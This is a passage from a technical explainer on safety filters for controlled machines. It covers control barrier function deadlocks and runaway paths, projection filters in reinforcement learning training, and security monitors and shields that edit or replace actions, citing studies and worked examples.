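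The goal is like the bottom of a valley, and the controller always steers the robot downhill. When the robot touches the obstacle, it slides downhill along the edge. It can get stuck where downhill points straight into the obstacle, because the edge is level there. A slight nudge will free the robot if that point is a crest along the edge, but if it is a dip, the robot will slide back.

The top of this obstacle would be a crest if the pull were equal in all directions, but the 6-to-1 pull makes it a dip, because moving sideways raises the robot more than going around the curve lowers it. According to Reis and colleagues, the point attracts nearby paths if the valley's contour line curves more sharply there than the obstacle does. The same happens with a plain projection filter. By a short calculation, a robot touching this obstacle anywhere within 66 degrees of the top slides back to the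 top.

Reis and colleagues used a slightly different program from the filter described above. It looked for the smallest command that was safe and made progress towards the goal, rather than correcting a separate controller's commands. When the two conditions conflicted, the program could relax the progress condition but not the safety condition.

A robot can also get trapped when its pull is equal in both directions. Suppose the first robot, with its equal pull towards (3, 0), meets two overlapping round obstacles of radius 1, centred at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). They form a notch at (−0.87, 0), facing the robot. A robot that touches either obstacle less than about 0.66 from the centre line slides into the notch and stays there, even after small disturbances. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*,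 give general conditions for deadlocks where several boundaries meet and for when those deadlocks attract nearby paths. Real rooms have many corners, so this case probably matters more in practice than the single round obstacle.

Engineers cannot remove every stuck point by tuning the filter. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a given safe set, the stuck points are the same whichever barrier h or function α the engineer picks. It also proves that a single obstacle of finite size on a flat plane has an odd number of stuck points, provided each one either attracts all nearby paths or is a saddle, which repels almost all of them. There is therefore always at least one. In the valley picture, this is because the obstacle's edge must have a highest point. If there is only one stuck point, it is a saddle, and if there are three,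 one of them attracts.

In one of their other examples, every point on a segment of the boundary is a stuck point, whatever stabilising linear controller the engineer uses. In another, an indented obstacle produces an attracting stuck point for every stabilising controller, so improving the controller behind the filter would not help.

### Endless circles and runaway paths

A filtered machine can also keep moving and never arrive. Mestres and colleagues describe a system in three dimensions that spirals towards a goal at the origin, with a ball of radius 1 centred 2 units away. The system's own motion pulls it inwards and rotates it, while the filter keeps pushing it away from the ball. At one distance, the push cancels the inward pull and leaves only the rotation. The system then travels forever around a circle of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface, a repeating path called a limit cycle.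 Every point on this path is safe, and an alarm that only detects stopped machines would miss it.

A machine can even keep moving further from its target while obeying its safety rule. Suppose a cart has position p and speed v, and the controller can set only its acceleration. The safety rule is v ≥ p − 1. Standing still at the target, p = 0, satisfies the rule comfortably. But at p = 2 the rule requires a speed of at least 1, which carries the cart further away, where the required speed is higher. The cart's distance from the target grows exponentially. An unfiltered controller could easily bring the cart back, but no controller can do so without breaking the rule.

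The rule is artificial, but it illustrates a general result. Mestres and colleagues prove that for any linear system with fewer independent controls than state variables, there is a safe set for which certain paths run off to infinity under every controller that keeps the system inside the set. Most vehicles meet this condition, because their engines and brakes change the speed directly and the position only indirectly.

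Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) explain such failures in *When are safety filters safe?* by looking at the part of the state that the barrier does not control. The barrier condition only keeps h from going negative. On the cart, holding h at zero means v = p − 1, so the position diverges while h stays constant. They give conditions under which the rest of the state stays bounded and warn that naive barrier filters can be dangerous.

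This problem is more serious than deadlock, because the engineer may have thought the filter covered every danger. A cart that leaves the building at high speed is unsafe even if it never breaks the written rule. The guarantee covers only the quantities in h, so somebody has to check whether the others can cause harm.

### Ways out and what they cost

Tuning can prevent some of these failures. If the unsafe region has a finite size, Mestres and colleagues show that a large enough constant a keeps paths that start in a chosen region bounded, and in two dimensions a large enough a also rules out limit cycles. A larger a lets the machine follow its original controller until it is closer to the edge. However, Choi and colleagues point out that this makes the filter more short-sighted, so the machine approaches danger faster and the filter corrects it later. A smaller a makes the filter more cautious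 but more restrictive.

Other repairs change the program itself. In their 2020 paper, Reis and colleagues added a constraint that rotates the valley whenever the robot nears the obstacle, so that the downhill direction never points straight into it. In their simulations, this removed the stuck point on top of the obstacle, and every path reached the goal. But the program must now track the rotation as well as the robot, and it no longer follows the controller's original goal function at every moment. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the paper assumed, without proof, that the program always has a solution. Their own modification doesn't need that assumption. It removes the deadlocks that the combined program can create away from the boundary and one type on the boundary, but other boundary deadlocks can remain.

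Reis and colleagues (2025) also mention two other approaches. One mathematically reshapes complicated obstacles into balls that move out of the robot's way. The other uses neural networks to predict how long a robot will be deadlocked and adjusts α while the robot moves. The second may shorten the time a robot spends stuck, but changing α cannot remove the points where it gets stuck.

Whether looking several steps ahead prevents these failures depends on what the software looks for. A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of commands that keeps every predicted state safe and ends in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. It picks the sequence whose first command is closest to the requested one, executes that command and searches again. If a later search fails, the machine can follow the rest of the last valid sequence and then switch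 to the backup controller.

This keeps the machine out of states that leave it no safe action, but it does not help the stuck robot. At (−1, 0), standing still is safe for as far ahead as the filter checks, and it is still the nearest permitted first command. The filter compares safe options by their first command alone, so it checks later steps for danger but not for progress.

To free the robot, the software has to compare whole sequences of moves by how close they get to the goal, as model predictive control does. The robot in the notch starts 3.87 units from the goal. It has to move out to 4.04 units from the goal, and travel about 1.4 units along the obstacle in total, before it is any closer than when it started. A program that looked only 1 unit ahead and judged each plan by its final distance from the goal would therefore leave the robot where it is. At 0.1 units per step, it would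 need to plan at least 14 steps ahead. Tan and Dimarogonas note that model predictive control usually takes a lot of computation and may not suit small onboard computers. The method also gives up the guarantee of staying near the controller's requested move, since moving sideways is further from that move than stopping.

With replanning, the barrier filter keeps running at high speed while a slower planner searches a map for a complete route and gives the controller a series of intermediate goals. For the notch, a single intermediate goal above the upper obstacle could be enough. The planner needs a reasonably accurate map, and a moving obstacle can make the route useless before the robot has finished it.

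The planner also has to detect that the robot is stuck. Position alone is a poor clue, since a robot may stop for good reasons, and a robot in a limit cycle never stops. The gap between the proposed and executed actions is much more informative. If the controller keeps proposing a speed of 4 while the robot's speed stays at 0, the robot almost certainly needs a new route. The filter already computes this gap every time it intervenes, so reporting it would take almost no extra computation.

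## Training a controller behind a projection filter

The stuck robot's controller could not change, so it would have requested the same speed forever. A controller that learns from experience might avoid such deadlocks if its training data reflects what the filter did. When a filter changes an action, the training program can link the resulting reward to the proposed action, the executed action, or both, and this choice affects what the controller learns.

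Many programs that learn to control machines train two neural networks together, a policy that proposes an action in each state and a critic that estimates the total future reward that will follow from an action. To improve the policy, the program calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises the critic's estimate fastest. It then moves the policy's proposals slightly in that direction. If small changes to the proposal don't affect the estimate, the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change.

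### Many proposals, one executed action

Suppose a filter limits an action to at most 1. It replaces proposals of 1.1 and 50 with 1, so both lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. When an action consists of several numbers, the filter moves all proposals on a line at right angles to the boundary of the permitted set to the same point. With the two heaters on a 2-kilowatt circuit, for example, (3, 1), (4, 2) and (12, 10) all become (2, 0). At a corner, where two limits meet, the filter replaces a wedge of proposals with a single action.

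How much the filter harms training depends on where the program puts it. Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment. The program then records each proposed action with the reward that followed, as if no filter existed, and the critic learns to estimate the value of proposed actions. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change.

Engineers can also make the filter the last layer of the policy. The policy's output is then the executed action, and the critic only has to estimate the value of permitted actions. But to adjust the policy, the program has to calculate backwards through the filter, multiplying two quantities:

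(change in value per unit of executed action) × (change in executed action per unit of proposal).

Suppose the filter caps actions at 1, the best action is 0.5, and the value of an executed action ũ is −(ũ − 0.5)². At ũ = 1, the derivative of the value with respect to ũ is −1, so a lower executed action would be better. But if the policy proposes 50, lowering the proposal to 49.9 still executes 1, so the derivative of ũ with respect to the proposal is zero. The product of the two derivatives is therefore zero, and the policy doesn't move towards 0.5 however accurate the critic is.

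With two heaters, the gradient disappears in only one direction. While the proposal is over the limit, raising the request for the first heater by 0.1 raises that heater's executed power by 0.05 and lowers the second's by 0.05. The controller can therefore learn to shift power from one heater to the other, but it cannot learn to use less than 2 kilowatts in total. At a corner of the permitted set, the gradient may disappear in every direction, leaving the controller unable to learn either.

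Treating the filter as part of the environment would cause the same trouble if the critic were perfect, because its estimate would be exactly flat for every proposal above 1. A real critic is a smooth approximation fitted to limited data, so it tends to round off the bend at 1. Its estimate may still slope slightly for proposals a little above the limit, and this error can guide the policy back, though it probably gives little guidance for a proposal of 50.

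Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return, meaning total reward, is the same in both arrangements, but whether training finds it is an open question. They also proved that the arrangements produce identical updates at every step for some algorithms. One is A2C, which picks actions at random from a distribution and whose critic estimates the value of states instead of actions. The arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives a single action for each state.

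### Charging the policy for corrections

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. The usual penalty is w‖u − ũ‖², the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions times a weight w. If executing 1 earns a reward of 1 and w is 0.1, the two proposals from before now earn:

- Proposal 1.1: 1 − 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.999
- Proposal 50: 1 − 0.1 × 49² = −239.1

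The critic can now learn that 1.1 is better than 50, so the policy has a direction to move in. With a fixed penalty for every intervention, the two proposals would score the same.

This doesn't repair the other arrangement, where the program still multiplies by zero when it calculates backwards through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues tested two alternatives for it. One adds the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss, which avoids the calculation through the filter. This penalty pulls proposals to the edge of the permitted set but no further, because the distance is then zero. The other, which they introduced, trains a second critic to estimate total future penalties. This critic can move proposals further inside the set if staying near the edge tends to cause corrections later.

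They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), steering a small robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times. The table shows average returns for TD3, and returns closer to zero are better. For each repair, the table gives the best result from four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.

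| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance term | With second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, putting the filter in the policy was much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge to a good policy. With repairs, at least one version matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment on every task, according to the statistical tests. Putting the filter in the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time, because the program has to work out how the filter's output responds to its input. The results also varied a lot between runs, and choosing the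 best of four weights makes the repaired versions look slightly better than they are.

Although the penalty is popular, with the filter in the environment it clearly improved results only for the quadrotor, and it worsened them for the pendulum and the building. In the building, the smallest penalty weight cut the average number of interventions from 17 to 3, and a weight of 1 eliminated them, but the return fell to −23.1. The policy had apparently learned to stay away from the limits even where reaching them would have saved money or kept the building comfortable.

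The penalty can also make performance worse. When A2C controlled the navigating robot, a penalty weight of 1 raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100 and lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor results on this task to the difficulty of balancing progress against safety, since the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, and to how well A2C already performed without a penalty.

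### Clipping in ordinary training code

Many training programs already contain a projection filter, because they clip actions to a permitted range. The policy often draws its actions from a bell curve, which has no upper or lower limit, but real motors have limits, so the program clips each action before executing it. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, noted that programs usually then updated the policy as if no clipping had happened.

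Fujita and Maeda proved that this doesn't bias the training. It only makes the updates noisier than necessary. Suppose the bell curve has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit is 1. About 34% of the drawn actions are then above the limit. If a drawn action turns out better than expected, the program moves the mean towards it, with a strength of (action − mean) / 0.5². That is 1.2 for an action of 1.1 and 4.8 for an action of 2. The filter replaces both actions with 1, so the difference between 1.2 and 4.8 is pure noise.

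Fujita and Maeda's correction gives every action clipped at the upper limit the same strength, 2.14 in this example, which is the average of the uncorrected strengths. The policy therefore moves in the same direction on average, but more steadily. In their simulated control tasks, the corrected version generally learned better.

Recording the executed action as though the policy had drawn it introduces a real bias. Every clipped action in the example would then get a strength of (1 − 0.8) / 0.5² = 0.8, less than half of the correct average. An engineer could easily make this mistake by "cleaning up" the training data to include only the actions the machine executed.

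*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) proved a general version for projection filters. If the policy draws its actions at random, the gradient stays unbiased as long as the program combines the probability of the proposed action with the value of the executed one. If the policy gives one definite action, the program has to include the filter's response to small changes in the proposal, the second quantity in the product above, since leaving it out generally biases the gradient. Including it does not prevent action aliasing, though, because a small change to a proposal of 50 still has no effect.

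Krasowski and colleagues benchmarked several ways of recording a filtered action. Recording the proposed action and adding a penalty worked best. For projection, recording the executed action also helped, but they recommended this only for algorithms designed to learn from actions the current policy did not choose.

Fujita and Maeda's correction was easy to add to existing code, and *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) soon extended it to a broader class of problems and gave a stronger guarantee of reduced noise. But it did not become standard, and *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) still described it as a "less-frequently used modification" of PPO, a popular training algorithm.

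### When the nearest permitted action is not the best one

Projection causes a different problem for Q-learning, which has no separate policy network. The program learns a function Q that estimates the value of every action in every state, and it proposes the action with the highest Q. If that action is forbidden, the filter executes the nearest permitted one. Gros and colleagues point out that the nearest permitted action may not be the permitted action with the highest Q, even when the program has learned the values of all permitted actions perfectly.

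Missing data makes this worse. Behind a working filter, the machine never executes a forbidden action, so the program has no data on what such actions would do and its values for them are guesses. If a guess is too high, the program will keep proposing that action, and the filter will keep substituting the nearest permitted one.

One solution is to search only the permitted actions for the one with the highest Q, both when choosing an action and when estimating the value of the next state during training. The filter then has nothing to correct. But Q can have many peaks, and searching through them at every step may be too slow for a machine that has to react many times a second.

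Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, propose a compromise. They keep the projection, which is quick to compute, but measure distance by how much value a change would cost. The filter minimises

(ũ − u)ᵀ W (ũ − u),

where the matrix W describes how sharply Q falls in each direction as the action moves away from the proposal. Technically, W is the negative of the matrix of second derivatives of Q at the proposed action.

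In the heater example, the request is (3, 1), so the filter has to cut 2 kilowatts. Suppose the second heater warms a room where precise control matters much more, so that cutting the heaters by c1 and c2 reduces the value by c1² + 9c2².

| Measure of distance | Executed action | Cuts | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Weighted by value | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.8 and 0.2 | 3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6 |

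Both actions obey the limit, and the weighted filter is as safe as the ordinary one because both use the same permitted set. The ordinary filter switches off the more important heater because it gives every kilowatt equal weight.

Lin and Xu prove that the weighted projection finds the best permitted action if the proposal is the peak of Q and Q has the same curvature everywhere, as in this example. If the curvature changes, the loss compared with the best action is at most LD³/(3μ³), where L measures how quickly the curvature changes, D is the furthest the filter may move the action in the weighted measure, and μ² is the smallest curvature. The bound grows with the cube of D, so large corrections are less reliable. The ordinary projection can sometimes do better, but not if the curvature is strong and steady enough and the two filters' corrections differ enough.

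In a simulation, a quadrotor following a path past obstacles stayed closer to its path near the obstacles and lost less value with the weighted filter, and the computing time was similar. This is encouraging, but it is only one simulated task.

The main practical difficulty is estimating W. The filter needs the curvature of Q at the proposed action, which is forbidden whenever the filter intervenes. Lin and Xu estimated Q from simulated flights by the original controller. A machine that has always operated behind a filter has no data from forbidden actions, so its estimate of W would partly rest on the same kind of guesses that cause trouble in Q-learning. Lin and Xu show that a small error in W causes only a limited loss of value, but someone still has to find out how large the error is.

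### Learning to depend on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter can come to rely on it. If forbidden proposals barely reduce the reward, training does little to discourage them. The policy may propose far too much thrust and still fly well because the filter always reduces the thrust to a sensible level.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this with a quadrotor flying a figure of eight. The boundary was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the whole path without crossing the boundary. During training, a predictive safety filter corrected every forbidden action, the program subtracted the squared penalty from the reward, and each flight started from a state the filter had confirmed as safe. They compared the resulting policies with others trained without a filter, some of which received a fixed penalty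 for each violation.

After training, they tested every policy in simulation with the filter on and again with it off. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
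| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies trained without a filter did better with the filter off, because they could then follow the path beyond the boundary. The policies trained with a filter and a small correction penalty failed almost completely when the filter was off. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, although results with the filter off varied widely. With the filter on, the return at this weight was less than 2% below the best.

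With the filter off, every group of policies broke the constraints, even those that flew well. Larger penalties led to fewer violations. The penalty encourages a policy to propose permitted actions but does not guarantee that it will, so a high return with the filter off does not justify removing the filter.

With the filter and a weight of 1, the drone broke the constraints in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% without a filter or penalty. It also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return in simulation probably took about twice as much computer time. The saving in steps is more useful on a real drone, where flights take time and crashes cost money.

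Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested policies trained in simulation on a real Crazyflie, a small research drone. Each policy flew five times with the filter on. The policy trained with the filter and a weight of 1 averaged 316, compared with 264 for the one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. But a policy trained with only a fixed penalty for violations averaged 312, so most of the improvement seems to come from including the constraint in training in some form. Training with the filter added little to final performance, though it greatly reduced violations during training.

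### What a log of executed actions leaves out

Suppose an evaluator must choose one of the quadrotor policies above using only a log of executed actions, recorded with the filter on. The log contains no violations for any policy, so the evaluator picks the one with the highest return, 214.1. That policy has a correction weight of 1 and loses 85% of its return without the filter. The evaluator can't tell from the log that the policy with a weight of 10, which scores only 3.4 points lower, depends on the filter far less.

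The quadrotor results in Markgraf and colleagues' study were similar. With TD3 and the filter in the environment, the filter intervened about 194 times on average when training included no penalty, and about 46 times with a penalty weight of 2. The average returns were −49.4 and −42.8, respectively, though the two groups overlapped. An evaluator who saw only executed actions would find two safe, fairly similar controllers, even though one proposed forbidden actions about four times as often.

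Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that a policy's dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter always stays on, which is reasonable as long as the filter also works. A filter can have a wrong model of the machine, receive false sensor readings as on Qantas 72, or fail to find any permitted action. When it misses a danger, the outcome depends on the quality of the policy's proposal. A policy whose proposals are nearly always permitted therefore gives the machine a second layer of protection that a filter-dependent policy does not.

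An evaluator therefore needs several records:

- The proposed and executed actions at every step, along with the machine's state and the constraint that forced any change.
- The intervention rate, which is the share of steps on which the filter changed the action.
- The size of every correction. An average is not enough, because one correction of 49 in 1,000 steps has the same average as a correction of 0.049 at every step.
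- Every occasion on which the filter found no permitted action and used a fallback.
- The return and the number of violations in simulation with the filter off. Running this test on a real machine could be dangerous.

The rate and size of interventions are more informative together. On the navigation task, A2C without a penalty had the best average return of the versions tested, even though the filter intervened about 57 times on average. The best permitted action there is often on the boundary, so a good policy may frequently propose something slightly beyond it. Frequent tiny corrections are much less worrying than occasional huge ones. A rate of zero can also be a bad sign, as the overcautious building controller shows.

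The tests with the filter off are especially important if training penalised corrections. A low intervention rate is then partly a result of that penalty, so it is weaker evidence that the policy would behave well in situations the training did not cover. The simulated tests can include such situations, but they are only as reliable as the simulator.

### A warning against projection

Krasowski and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that "we would not recommend action projection based on our experience". They compared projection with replacing each forbidden action with a random permitted one, and with restricting the policy's choice to permitted actions in advance. They used five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor. Random replacement performed best on average and needed fewer interventions than projection.

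They gave several reasons. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection with no solution, so the program needed a backup. Projection was also complicated to implement. It usually puts the machine at the very edge of what is allowed, which tends to make the permitted set small at the next step. A few forbidden proposals in a row can shrink it until hardly any choice remains. They suggested projecting to a point slightly inside the set instead, with a margin that the program could learn. But projection may be the most practical choice, they said, for engineers who already have a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

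Later work by Markgraf and colleagues, who include three of the benchmark's authors, partly answers this by showing that projection can train good policies if engineers deal with action aliasing. The benchmark had already suggested this, since adding a penalty improved projection enough for it to outperform the average policy trained without a filter.

The numerical problems remain. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let their filter exceed the drone's limits slightly, with a penalty, so that it would always find a solution. As a result, the drone still broke the constraints in 0.22% of training steps. Lin and Xu also allowed some slack in their simulation. Such slack is often sensible in practice, but it gives up part of the strict guarantee that made the filter attractive.

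The later studies also did not test projection against random replacement, which was the benchmark's main comparison. Both of the benchmark's tasks involved balancing, where the best action often lies well inside the permitted set and a random permitted action may do little harm. Staying close to the proposed action should matter more when the best route runs along the edge of the permitted set, as it does for a robot passing between obstacles. A fair test would compare the two methods on such a task, with the same penalty for both.

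## Shields and security monitors that edit a sequence of actions

Suppose a hospital's computer may dispense a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the prescription, and the computer proposes "prescribe, dispense". A filter could find the nearest permitted sequence by counting the actions it adds or removes. Adding "check" gives "prescribe, check, dispense", and removing "dispense" leaves "prescribe". Both results obey the rule and differ from the proposed sequence by one action.

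If the pharmacist did the check but forgot to record it, adding the entry corrects the record, while removing "dispense" withholds a drug for no reason. If nobody did the check, the new entry is false and the patient may get the wrong drug. The computer could also hold the drug until a pharmacist had checked it, which would produce the same log as the false entry: "prescribe, check, dispense".

Unequal weights would break the tie, much as Lin and Xu's filter weighs each change by the resulting loss of value. But the right weights depend on whether anyone did the check and how urgently the patient needs the drug, and the sequence doesn't include either fact.

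### Monitors that can only halt

This choice did not arise in the early theory of security monitors, which left out repairs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. One example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it halts the program at any attempt to send.

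Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a program breaks at a definite point, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer may still come. The hospital rule is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce it by allowing "prescribe" and stopping the system at "dispense".

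A monitor that can only halt a program still cannot enforce some policies. It can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. It also cannot enforce "no user waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Schneider remarks in a footnote that substituting an acceptable step is "not materially different" from halting. That is true for Schneider's question of what rules a monitor can enforce, and it is also true of notifying the program and letting it choose another step. In a hospital, however, the three responses differ a great deal. Halting stops the service for every patient. Substitution gives the choice of the next step to whoever designed the monitor. Notification leaves that choice to the person who made the request, who may know whether the check took place.

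### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described a monitor as an editor that reads the actions a program intends and outputs the ones that actually happen. An automaton is a machine with a set of states and fixed rules for what to do in each. They compared four types:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions.
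- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions.
- An edit automaton can halt the program, drop actions and add them.

A security monitor that edits a sequence of actions should be sound, meaning that every output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeyed the rule. In the strict version, the monitor must pass on each action of a valid sequence before it looks at the next. A looser version allows an equivalent output, such as one that closes a file once instead of twice.

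Let σ be the proposed sequence, σ′ the executed one, and P(σ) the statement that σ obeys the rule. The looser version then requires that

P(σ′) holds, and if P(σ) holds, σ′ has the same effect as σ.

If σ breaks the rule, the second condition has no force. The executed sequence has to be permitted, but it need not have anything to do with the proposed one. All of these responses to "prescribe, dispense" therefore satisfy both requirements:

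| Response | Executed sequence |
|---|---|
| Halt | Prescribe, then nothing more for any patient |
| Suppress "dispense" | Prescribe |
| Insert "check" | Prescribe, check, dispense |
| Replace "dispense" with another prescription | Prescribe, prescribe |

The last response is absurd, but it is as sound and transparent as the others.

Ligatti and colleagues also note that a monitor may be unable to insert some actions because it cannot produce the data they require, such as a password or secret key. A hospital could use this limit to prevent its filter from forging a "check" entry, by making the entry valid only with a pharmacist's digital signature and giving the filter no access to the signing key. The filter could still withhold the drug or send the prescription to a pharmacist for review.

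### Different repairs for the same rule

Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found that this freedom had caused confusion in the theory's running example, a market where customers must pay for the apples they take and paying before taking is equivalent to paying after. Ligatti's group had published a diagram of an edit automaton for this market and a theorem showing how to build one for any rule of this kind. Bielova and Massacci used the theorem to build a second automaton, then compared both with what they expected from the written rule.

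| Proposed | Expected | Automaton in the diagram | Automaton from the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for 1, take 1 | Pay for 1, take 1 | Take 1, pay for 1 | Pay for 1, take 1 |
| Take 1, pay for 2, take 2 | Pay for 2, take 2 | Warning | Nothing |
| Take 1, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | Warning, browse, pay for 2, take 2 | Warning, take 2, pay for 2 | Nothing |

The automata output the same actions for the valid purchase, though in a different order, and their outputs differ for both invalid ones. The automaton from the recipe outputs the longest valid beginning of the sequence. Here the customer started by taking an apple without paying for it, so the automaton outputs nothing and drops even a later purchase that the customer paid for in full.

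The two researchers later described the same problem in a real hospital's process for dispensing drugs. Under the existing theory, a monitor could block every doctor's requests for every drug as soon as one doctor left out a required entry, and still be sound and transparent. Once a sequence has broken a safety property, nothing later can make it valid again, so the theory doesn't require the monitor to preserve the requests that follow. A more useful monitor would treat each prescription as a separate sequence and reject only the faulty one.

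They then proposed a third requirement, predictability. Roughly, if a sequence is almost valid, the monitor's output should be close to its output for the nearby valid sequence. The idea resembles continuity in calculus, where a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Suppose a hospital dispenses 300 drugs in a day and a doctor forgets one entry for the first. Predictability would rule out a monitor that then blocks the other 299.

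A limit on the number of edits doesn't determine how to repair the sequence "prescribe, dispense". Inserting "check" produces the valid sequence "prescribe, check, dispense", and removing "dispense" produces the valid sequence "prescribe". Each repair takes one edit, so any limit will accept both or reject both, even though the results are two edits apart.

### Building a shield by solving a game

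A traffic light has to show something at every moment, so a monitor cannot halt it. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a filter for such systems called a shield. A shield checks discrete outputs, and a program builds it from a formal rule. Engineers often write the rule in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

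Their main example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

- The two roads never have green lights at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green cannot pass directly from one road to the other. Both lights must be red in between.

The program treats the problem as a game between the environment, which controls when emergency vehicles arrive, and the system, which sets the lights and loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program first marks every state in which a rule is broken. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning region. The shield passes on any output that keeps the system in this region and replaces any other.

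*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a water tank to show why the program has to work backwards. The tank must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and once opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could reach 100 litres before the valve may close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

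The time needed to build a shield can grow exponentially with the size of the rules. Bloem and colleagues' tool built the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, but it had not finished after an hour on some sets of rules for a computer bus.

### What counts as a small deviation

The general definition in *Shield Synthesis* allows any measure of distance that increases whenever the shield's output differs from the controller's. For their actual shields, Bloem and colleagues measured distance in time steps, so a "k-stabilizing" shield may deviate for at most k steps in a row after a violation. If the controller makes another mistake during this period, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but no longer limits its deviations.

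Counting the steps at which a shield must intervene can identify the better replacement. In one test, a faulty controller switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield could have left the farm road green, but then it would have had to intervene again at the next step to create a red phase. It turned both lights red instead because that required only one intervention.

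In other cases, several corrections have the same count. Suppose only the first two rules apply, no emergency vehicle is near, and the controller turns both lights green. The shield can give green to the highway, to the farm road or to neither, and each correction takes one step. Bloem and colleagues assume that the highway gets the green light.

After a correction, the shield also has to infer which valid output the controller should have produced, because the rules for the next step depend on it. It tracks every possibility and uses later outputs to eliminate some. This does not always work. Suppose a controller must choose one of two modes at the start and keep it forever, and its first output is invalid. If the shield picks one mode and the controller continues in the other, the shield has to overwrite every output from then on, so no finite k limits the deviation even though the controller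 made only one mistake.

A temporary disagreement of this kind occurred in a test with a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a computer may send data. Once a burst of four transfers starts, nothing else may start until it ends. A bug made the arbiter start a second burst one step early, and the shield suppressed the start. The arbiter received no signal that this had happened, so it counted through a burst that had never begun. The bus was free at the next step, but the arbiter left it unused for three steps. This resembles integrator windup, because the arbiter updated its internal count as if its proposed action had taken effect. A signal from the shield could have prevented the delay.

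### Restricting the choice or correcting it

Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning and described two places to put them. A preemptive shield acts before the learner chooses, giving it a list of safe actions at every step. The learner picks from that list, so the shield never substitutes one action for another.

The learner can propose any action, and a post-posed shield then replaces it if it is unsafe. The learner receives the executed action and the reward, and updates its estimate for that action. For the rejected action, it can record either a punishment or the same reward. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, as with a projection filter, so the shield has to stay on after training.

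A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list of permitted actions as input. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the learner doesn't need to know about the shield. However, their general proof that learning still converges assumes that the learner can see the shield's internal state. In the water tank example, when the tank holds 50 litres, the shield lets the valve close if it opened three seconds ago but not if it opened one second ago, so a learner that sees only the water level would get inconsistent results from the same proposed action.

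The basic post-posed shield executes an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action rather than looking for the nearest one. Alshiekh and colleagues improve on this by letting the learner rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This uses the learner's preferences instead of the designer's measure of distance, which is useful when the actions have no natural distance, but the result depends on the quality of the ranking. If the hospital's computer ranked "dispense" first and "request a check" second, the shield would request a real check.

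The ranking helped in one of their experiments, where a simulated robot had to visit two places in a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best route. Learners that proposed a single action or received punishments found worse routes. A ranking may help because each correction can update the estimates for up to four actions at once.

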